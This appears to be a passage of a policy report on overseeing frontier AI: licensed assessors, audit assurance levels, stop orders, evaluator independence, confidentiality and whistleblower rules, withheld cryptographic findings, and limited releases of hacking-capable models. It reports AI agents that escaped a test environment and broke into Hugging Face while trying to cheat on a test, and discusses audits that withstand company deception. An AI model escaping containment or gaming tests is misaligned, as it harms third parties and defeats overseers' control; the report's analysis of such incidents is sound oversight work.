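The Under Secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that impaired its work, or if it broke its duties under the bill. The assessor would also lose its licence if a change compromised its independence, if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified failed to meet the standard. The last ground would not apply if the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the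 developer failed to make.

That exception is clever because it rewards an assessor for putting bad news in writing, but another part of the bill weakens the incentive. Nobody could sue a licensed assessor over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and an assessor that had followed the rules could not be liable at all. Some protection makes sense, since few insurers would cover an unlimited claim for a catastrophe, but a cap on damages would be better than a rule that also protects careless assessors.

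### The separate compliance audit

The bill also requires an annual compliance audit, separate from the IVO's assessment. The audit would apply to "large" developers too, and the auditor would not need a licence. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially followed its own safety framework, while an IVO assesses whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough.

The developer could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other. The auditor would also examine internal controls, including whether the staff responsible for the framework have real authority. A very large developer would need both the audit and the assessment.

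### What an audit lets an outsider believe

"Audited" can mean a week spent with one product or a year inside the company. To make the difference visible, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. (The lead author also led the 2018 report on malicious use.) The access levels AL1 to AL3 describe what testers can see, while the assurance levels describe how confident an outsider can be in an audit's conclusions. They imply roughly the following:

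| Level | What the auditors do | What an outsider could believe | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audit a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | The system was as described at the time, if the company was truthful | Yes; the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | The company's main safety claims fit its internal records, though a determined deception could succeed | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
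| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems and processes | The company manages its risks as it claims, with little need to take its word for it | No |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, with methods that withstand deception | The company is hiding nothing that would materially change the conclusion | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. The break-ins of 2026 are a good argument for AAL-2 because they happened during tests, and an audit confined to a product on sale could have missed the conditions that led to them. The FRONTIER Act's assessors would have access similar to AAL-2, since they could question staff and read internal records.

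An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. This would have been useful for Claude Mythos Preview, because a newer version overtook its test results within a month.

Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including Apollo Research and UL Solutions, a product-testing company, so they have an interest in a market for audits. But they also know what current assessments leave out, and their conclusion that the two highest levels are not yet feasible is unflattering to auditors.

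### An industry body on the FINRA model

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The industry funds FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. Under Hassabis's plan, as described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but later companies would have to take part to release a model in the United States. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

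Such a body could pay industry salaries, which a government office would struggle to match. Unless the rules that require testing also say what happens to a model that does badly, a developer could submit its model, receive an alarming report and still release it on schedule.

FINRA's funding model also works because it oversees about 3,000 firms and doesn't depend on any one of them. A frontier AI body would get most of its money from perhaps five companies, and if one threatened to withhold its share, the body would have to worry about paying its staff. The law would therefore need to make the payments compulsory from the start, even while testing was voluntary.

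FINRA tries to limit industry influence by having public governors outnumber industry representatives on its board. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that this protection can erode as the public members' own interests change. It recommends using only money from outside the industry to pay for defining "safe" and "tested", and using company money for shared testing equipment. This division is sensible because the definitions determine which models pass, so a company that shaped them would have little need to influence individual tests.

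The body would also have early access to every leading lab's models, which would make it a prime target for foreign spies. Brokerage regulators have never had to protect secrets of that kind, so the body would need security closer to an intelligence agency's, with the secrecy that goes with it.

### When the tester finds a danger

At present, developers don't have to act on a bad result from CAISI or AISI, because both test by voluntary agreement. In California, a developer has to act on an alarming result only if its own safety framework commits it to do so.

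OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June 2026, would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI had the staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

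Fatima Faisal Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, examines the blueprint line by line in a paper of the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). She argues that a "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advice if it cannot stop a release. She accepts that keeping a single government censor out of release decisions has real value. But a developer can still release a model after a warning is published, and compensation for a biological attack would come only after the harm was done.

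The weakest part is the deadline rule, which automatically permits a model's release if testing isn't finished in time. If an office can test one model a month under a 30-day limit and three companies submit models on the same day, two models go on sale untested. Companies would learn to submit in busy months to avoid testing. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension, which in this example would give the office time to test a second model.

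OpenAI's plan has one sanction that gives companies a reason to wait for a safety evaluation. Federal agencies could not use frontier models without a recognised one, so a developer that skipped it would lose government customers. That would matter much less to a company that sold mainly to the public.

A week later Anthropic (2026) published a framework that treats an unfinished test in the opposite way. If the evaluator had too little time or access, or found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards, an agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could also restrict a model already in use. Anthropic presents these powers as options and suggests ways to limit them, such as requiring the agency to go to court, or allowing it to act only on a listed violation and not on its own assessment of the risk.

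That last limit goes too far, because government scientists would have no grounds to act even if they knew a qualified private evaluator had wrongly cleared a model.

The two companies' rules would work better together, because each side would then bear the consequences of its own delays. If the developer was late in giving access, the agency's deadline should be paused until it did. If the agency was slow, it should get one short extension, after which the developer could go ahead.

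The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure for stopping a model. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use:

1. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and would last up to 45 days. The Secretary would first have to give the company a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time.
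2. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request.
3. A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding on the current facts.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. By default, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it through distillation.

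The Secretary would have a lot of freedom to decide which risks are "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. A model might qualify because the risk exists today, even if nobody expects an attack soon. Courts could not review a provisional order until there was a final order, except on constitutional grounds, so a company might lose several weeks of sales to a mistaken order.

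The short time limits make that power easier to accept. The bill is weaker in the ordinary case where the assessor finds poor safeguards but no imminent catastrophe, because the developer can promise improvements and release the model anyway. The obvious remedy is to hold back the affected capability, or limit it to selected users, until the same assessor has retested it. For a weak filter, the delay might be only days.

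### When the company pays the assessor

A common objection to private assessors is that they may overlook problems to avoid losing a client. In 2000, for example, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the following year.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years, and gave the choice of auditor to independent members of the company's board. It also created a public board to inspect the auditors. Companies still pay their auditors, so the law limits the conflict of interest without removing it.

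AI assessors would face the same pressure more strongly. Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. If three licensed assessors divided five developers among them, each would have one or two clients, and losing one could halve its income or put it out of business. Rotating the lead partner would do little to reduce this dependence.

One problem with the bond-rating agencies that misjudged mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis was that the companies issuing the bonds could choose which agency rated them. Anthropic calls the AI equivalent "evaluator shopping". It suggests that government agencies rate the evaluators and, at least in high-stakes cases, assign the best ones to developers at random. It also suggests that a common fund could pay the evaluators.

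Good evidence for this approach comes from pollution auditing. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues had auditors assigned to factories at random, paid from a central pool and subject to spot checks. These auditors reported emissions more truthfully than auditors hired by the factories, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Measuring emissions is also much easier than evaluating a frontier model.

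With a small change, the FRONTIER Act could adopt the idea by having developers pay a fee to the Commerce Department, which would assign them a licensed assessor for a fixed term. Brundage and colleagues would add standard contract terms and a waiting period before people move between assessors and AI companies, in either direction. These measures would take away the developer's easiest way to punish an assessor, though assessors could still have reasons to fear developers.

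### Finding enough assessors

Khan doubts that enough people are qualified to audit frontier AI, and the FRONTIER Act partly allows for a shortage. Its assessment duty starts a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an assessor with the capacity to take on a client. If nobody qualified, the duty would never start. The bill would require Congress's audit office to report each year on how many assessors there are and how independent they seem, which would at least make a shortage public.

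A shortage of assessors also weakens the threat of losing a licence. After Andersen collapsed, only four large accounting firms remained, and regulators have had to consider the effects of losing another. An Under Secretary with only two competent AI assessors would hesitate to revoke either one's licence, even for good reason.

Khan argues that because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessors could be quicker to set up than private ones and easier to keep independent of the companies. They could also work with classified information about weapons and hacking. Private schemes make more sense when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, as with cloud services sold to federal agencies. She notes that an earlier House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget. Much of that would go on hiring staff in competition with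 the labs, where most of the candidates now work.

She is probably right about testing for dangerous capabilities. Few models need it, and government experts know things about weapons that private assessors don't. Continuously reading a company's records and checking its corrections requires more people and less secret information, so it suits licensed assessors better. Using both would also prevent a worried client or White House from suppressing a finding alone, provided that each tester could report to Congress as well as to the Commerce Department.

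## What do confidentiality agreements protect, and what do they hide?

A tester who finds a danger can warn officials or the public only if no contract or secrecy rule forbids it. Most people who know much about an unreleased model have accepted at least one such restriction. Five kinds are relevant here, and they differ in whom they bind and in the consequences of a breach. The legal penalties in the table are those under US law.

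| Form of secrecy | Whom it binds | How long it lasts | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's contract | Current and former staff | Usually as long as the information stays confidential | The job, a lawsuit and, under OpenAI's 2024 terms, the employee's shares |
| Tester's nondisclosure agreement | The testing organisation and its staff | Whatever the contract says | A lawsuit, and access to later models |
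| Protection of reports held by an agency | Officials with access | Until the law or the agency allows release | For federal officials, dismissal and up to a year in prison |
| Government classification | Mainly people cleared to see the information | Often 10 or 25 years, with extensions | The clearance and, in serious cases, years in prison |
| Developer's decision to withhold a finding | Nobody directly; the company relies on its contracts | As long as the company likes | Nothing, if the company itself decides to publish |

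Some of the information that confidentiality agreements cover deserves protection, but for different lengths of time. A training method is a trade secret that may be worth hiding from rivals for years, though officials can see it without harm. A flaw in a safety filter needs secrecy only until the company fixes it. Instructions for growing a pathogen stay dangerous however old they are. A contract that covers "all non-public information" protects all three, but it also covers facts that are merely embarrassing.

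### What testers can publish

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 under a standard nondisclosure agreement. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's public account. METR said this condition applied to none of the other reports on its website. Legal review for trade secrets is easy to defend, but requiring approval from communications staff is much harder to justify because their job is to protect the company's reputation.

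The terms were somewhat better when METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations on intellectual-property grounds, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

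METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the text said so. This is useful because readers learn whether something important is missing without learning what it is. They still have to trust METR's judgement of what is important. METR depends on good relations with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledges that these concerns affected its decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits for the investigation.

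The scope of the investigation probably hid more than the redactions did. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation or its planned fixes. A redaction statement doesn't cover documents that the investigators never asked to see.

Air-crash investigations in the United States work the other way round. The National Transportation Safety Board decides what to publish, and an airline or manufacturer that takes part may not release investigative information without the board's consent. AI testers have no such legal authority, so they have to bargain for the right to publish. A fair agreement would include at least these terms:

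- The developer can remove only listed kinds of information, such as training methods, unfixed security flaws and instructions for causing harm. It can't remove or soften the overall conclusion.
- It has a fixed period, say 14 days, to ask for removals. After that the testers can publish.
- The report marks each removal and gives the reason for it.
- The testers can give their full findings to a named agency at any time, without the developer's permission.

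A developer can refuse to sign the last of these, so a legal duty to warn would be stronger. The FRONTIER Act would create one for licensed assessors. Anthropic has pitched Congress a draft bill with a similar duty, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The 72 hours should run from the finding instead, because an evaluator who found the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could otherwise lawfully say nothing until the end.

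### Reports in government files

A developer that reports a weakness to an agency doesn't want an attacker or a rival to obtain the report through a public-records request. SB 53 therefore exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, and whistleblower reports from California's Public Records Act. Cal OES can share reports with other parts of government, but according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, the agency must first consider trade secrets and security. From 2027, the attorney general will publish an anonymised annual summary of the whistleblower reports.

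A California Legislature analysis shows that legislators made a late change to the bill, removing internal-use assessments from its public disclosure requirements and having companies send confidential summaries to Cal OES instead. The full assessments might well have contained details useful to an attacker. But the public now gets no information about models it has no other way to learn about, even though a short, redacted public version would have been possible.

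SB 53 already has sensible rules for redacting the documents that companies must publish. A developer can remove text to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The attorney general can compare the two versions if somebody later suspects that the company hid a broken promise by calling it a trade secret.

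### A framework that is unpublished but not classified

The White House finished the voluntary testing framework under Executive Order 14409 by 1 August 2026. Two days later an official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

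Officials have a reason to keep the tests secret, because developers might train models to pass them, but that doesn't explain why officials withhold the rest.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent a letter asking the White House to publish the document. In *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, Stan (2026) reports their complaint that secrecy entrenches the largest labs and leaves everyone else uninformed. The White House had previewed the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

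Officials could fairly defend showing a draft to three firms by saying that they consulted the few companies whose models were likely to qualify, but agencies that consult on a draft normally publish the final version. A large lab's lawyers can now plan a release around rules that smaller competitors have never seen.

The order makes government access subject to nondisclosure requirements, but those requirements are also secret. The public therefore doesn't know whether a company may tell its customers that its model did badly, or whether an official who saw something alarming may tell Congress. The White House could publish the requirements, the procedure for joining and the limits on what officials may do with a model without revealing any test questions.

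### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

Employees usually learn of a danger before any tester or official does. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Unlike a nondisclosure agreement, this forbids even criticism of the company based on public facts, so it has little to do with protecting trade secrets. Vox reported that the agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed.

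Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half of them signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The request was modest because it put internal complaints first, but it would have required companies to accept leaks they thought unjustified.

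### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI said of the three safety researchers it fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*), but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face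 attack.

Korbak's account is quite different. He wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a joint letter to OpenAI's safety committees. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* argues that the investigation was unprecedented, that the company was still writing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they then stood.

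Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case was unrelated to METR. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and she says its IT staff failed to remove the access when she asked. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*.

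Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing private or sensitive material, and the researchers are defending their own conduct in their letter. But the central disagreement about METR is narrower than the publicity suggests. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say they were changing week by week. The company could settle much of this by publishing the rules that governed contact with METR in July and August, with any sensitive parts removed.

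Even if the dismissals were justified, OpenAI's silence about the reasons will probably make outside investigations harder, because an employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong is likely to give the next investigator shorter answers. METR's investigators returned to OpenAI's offices twice after their first visit because they needed fuller data and answers from staff. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep a promise that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Evaluators with that access would talk to staff every day, so they would need written rules even more.

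### What whistleblower law covers

Under SB 53, as published on FindLaw, a frontier developer can't use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a risk or breach.

Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this definition could cover a few members of the safety team or almost anyone who works on information security, and that a court may have to decide. Other employees are also protected if they report a violation of the law, such as a false statement about risk or a missing incident report, but not if they report a danger that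 involves no violation.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly briefings to the board. The briefings give directors information that doesn't pass through the chief executive. But an employee can use the channel in good faith without meeting the stricter test of reasonable cause. If the company then identifies and punishes that employee, the statute may give no remedy.

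The protection has three larger weaknesses:

- **The threshold is high.** A danger to 40 people falls short of the 50-person limit in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and a cyberattack that a human directs falls outside the definition altogether.
- **The state's penalty is tiny.** The Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.002% of a year's sales. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious deterrent, particularly as the employer then has to prove that it would have acted anyway.
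- **Outsiders have no protection.** Legislators removed contractors from the bill, and companies that evaluate models were never in it. A developer can stop working with a tester who warned the state.

The protected recipients don't include the press or private evaluators such as METR. This part of the law therefore wouldn't protect an employee who was fired for giving an outside investigator more than the company allowed, even if the information was true and important. The obvious amendment would protect staff who answer questions from an evaluator the company invited.

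Federal proposals go further. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" threat to national security or to people's health and safety. They would not have to show that anyone broke the law or that 50 lives were at stake. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and included contractors. Sayidali and colleagues consider this standard better suited to AI because many of the worst risks are not yet illegal. Federal law has used it for government employees for decades, so courts would have precedent to draw on.

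One example is an OpenAI employee who had noticed, before July 2026, that agents might escape from the company's test environment. It is unclear whether that person could safely have told the government under current law. To be protected under SB 53, the employee would have needed to foresee a catastrophe, but the agents actually broke into another company while trying to cheat on a test. The federal standard would fit that warning much better. It would still be uncertain whether an unpaid evaluator like METR counts as a contractor, and Congress should state explicitly that it does.

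### Withholding a discovery

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. Because the flaws are mathematical, an ordinary software patch can't fix them. They don't affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

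The companies told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and restricted access to the findings. They plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027.

Withholding the methods is easy to defend, because an attacker could use them before banks and hospitals have replaced the affected systems. Leaving out the algorithms' names is harder to defend but still reasonable. Security staff could use the names to decide what to replace first, but attackers would also learn where to look, and the government advises moving to the new standards anyway. Withholding the dates does the least for security. The dates might reveal how fast the models are improving, but without them nobody outside can check whether the companies reported "promptly" or how long officials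 knew before they warned anyone.

Secrecy also made the public warning confusing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the week before the statement. On Monday Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. On Wednesday the NSA urged organisations to speed up their encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was.

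The companies could have prevented some of this by preparing their joint statement for Wednesday. A warning that says roughly what is wrong, what is safe and what to do would have given attackers no more information on Wednesday than it did on Saturday. Outside confirmation also helps. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which Washington had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. A second government can check a secret finding this way without publishing it, although these two governments are close allies with an interest in intelligence gathering.

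That interest is a reason for some caution about telling the NSA first, because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them. It once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. After its tool for exploiting the flaw leaked, criminals and hostile states used it, most famously in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. In the cryptography case, the NSA publicly urged a faster move to safer standards, which is good evidence that it put defence first. Still, other countries depend on the same cryptography and had to wait for the US government to decide when to tell them.

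Anthropic seems to have handled its two cryptographic results sensibly, publishing the impractical attack and withholding the one that affected systems in use. Companies also withhold findings for reasons unrelated to security. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relays a WIRED report that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative economic findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, rejected the criticism in an internal memo, according to Windows Central. The outside evidence doesn't settle the dispute, but a company couldn't justify withholding a forecast of job losses on security grounds, because the forecast wouldn't help an attacker.

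### Patent secrecy and nuclear secrets

Governments have older ways to keep private research secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office must order an application kept secret if a defence agency finds that publishing it would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. More than 5,000 orders are in force. An inventor who breaks one can lose the patent, pay a fine of up to $10,000 and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation, but an AI developer that withholds a finding at the government's request has no similar right.

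The NSA used this power against cryptographers. In 1978 the patent office, at the NSA's request, imposed secrecy on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The university objected publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months.

Patent secrecy fits AI badly because it begins with a patent application. A company that finds a way to break encryption has no reason to patent it. A secrecy order also does little about a second team that makes the same discovery and never applies for a patent. By December 2026, two companies had separately found weaknesses, which suggests that others can too.

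Nuclear law is much stricter. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about designing atomic weapons or producing their fuel as "restricted data" from the moment someone creates it, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. A person who passes it on intending to harm the United States can face life in prison.

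The government tested the rule in 1979, when it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had pieced the article together from public sources and interviews. Six months later another publication printed similar information, and the government dropped the case. Even with its strictest secrecy law, the government could not suppress an idea that other people could work out for themselves.

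A born-secret rule for AI would be even worse. Legislators would have to define in advance which ideas are dangerous, and a student who asked a chatbot a clever question about encryption might commit a crime by reading the answer. Nuclear secrecy is also easier to rely on because someone who learns how a bomb works still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to hide. An attacker who learns of a flaw in widely used software may need only a laptop. Keeping a bomb design secret also left nobody with anything to repair, but millions of organisations have to replace weak cryptography and need at least part of the secret to do so.

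The custom among software security researchers is a better model. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details after a set period, often 90 days. The deadline gives the maker time to write a fix and a reason to hurry. Replacing cryptography takes far longer than 90 days, and no single maker can do it, but a set publication date would still help. Anthropic and OpenAI could promise to publish their methods and discovery dates at a stated time after the migration, unless a panel of independent cryptographers agreed to a delay.

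Under that custom and the older laws, people did not have to protect secrets that a machine could rediscover. The companies can keep the written proof secret, but anyone allowed to use the models that found the weaknesses might be able to find them again. Anthropic says that both companies are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. Until those safeguards are reliable, keeping the method secret also requires limiting who can use the models.

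## How does release to selected users work?

In a limited release, a developer lets chosen people or organisations use a model before the public can, or instead of the public. The developer has to decide who qualifies, check who they are, set terms, watch for abuse and remove anyone who breaks the terms. If that goes well, it gives more people access. The main cases of 2026 involved models that are good at hacking, which developers released this way to give defenders a head start.

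### Applying for access and losing it

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the steps in unusual detail. The programme loosens the company's filters against hacking for security professionals who pass its checks. Since 6 October 2026 it has had three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
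| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes the work they want to do.

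A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must also show that it does this work professionally, for example with a recent credit for finding a published flaw. A small firm without such proof can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access.

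Approval normally covers work on the applicant's own systems. A security company that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission for each service, and the clients can't prompt the model themselves. Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage. The model's filters on biology stay in place for approved users.

Initial checks can't show what a user will do later, and a thief may take over an honest employee's account. Anthropic therefore requires most participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, and it makes participants replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys even in the lowest tier. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

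### Renting the model or handing it over

These controls work only while the model stays on computers that the developer or its cloud providers run. A developer that gives a partner the weights can write the same terms into a contract, but it can't see what the partner asks the model, add a filter later or close an account. If the partner leaks the weights, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, the release is no longer limited.

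Anthropic has also tried giving people indirect access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 21 August 2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and give the customer only a result, such as a suggested patch. The customer cannot ask the model for an attack. This suits a small hospital well, because it needs the patch and probably has nobody who could use the model directly.

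The method is less safe for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and submit for scanning. A precise description of a flaw in a widely used program helps an attacker almost as much as it helps the program's maintainers. A company that offers such scans therefore still needs to know who requests them.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019, but at first published only a version about a twelfth of that size. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while outside researchers studied how people might misuse GPT-2. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and that readers found the full model's text only marginally more credible than the previous version's.

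By then two graduate students had published their own copy of the full model. The episode can't show whether the delay prevented misuse or there was little to prevent. OpenAI also put weights on the internet at each stage, so it could slow the release but not reverse it.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. InfoQ (2026) reported that people on Reddit recalled OpenAI's GPT-2 and asked whether the warnings were marketing. Anthropic had much better evidence for its warnings than OpenAI had in 2019. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Willison (2026) accepted the case for restriction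 on the day of the launch, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

Project Glasswing gave the model to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic named 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. It offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

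Anthropic chose the first partners itself, though it was discussing the model with US officials. The White House opposed wider access at one stage, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Claw Times relays at third hand. Officials reportedly worried about security and about other customers' demand interfering with the government's own use of the model. If officials did have the second concern, the government had a conflict of interest, because it was advising on who else should get a service it wanted for itself.

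On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, after what it called close collaboration with partners and the government. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access.

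The limits then loosened in stages. Later in June, the public got Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters that block hacking work. The government soon suspended it under export controls until 1 July. In August, large business customers could have their code scanned by a successor, Mythos 5, but could not use the model directly. On 6 October, 26 weeks after the launch, individuals who passed the identity checks could apply to use newer Mythos models with looser filters, and Glasswing's members moved to the Specialized Access tier.

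### GPT-5.6

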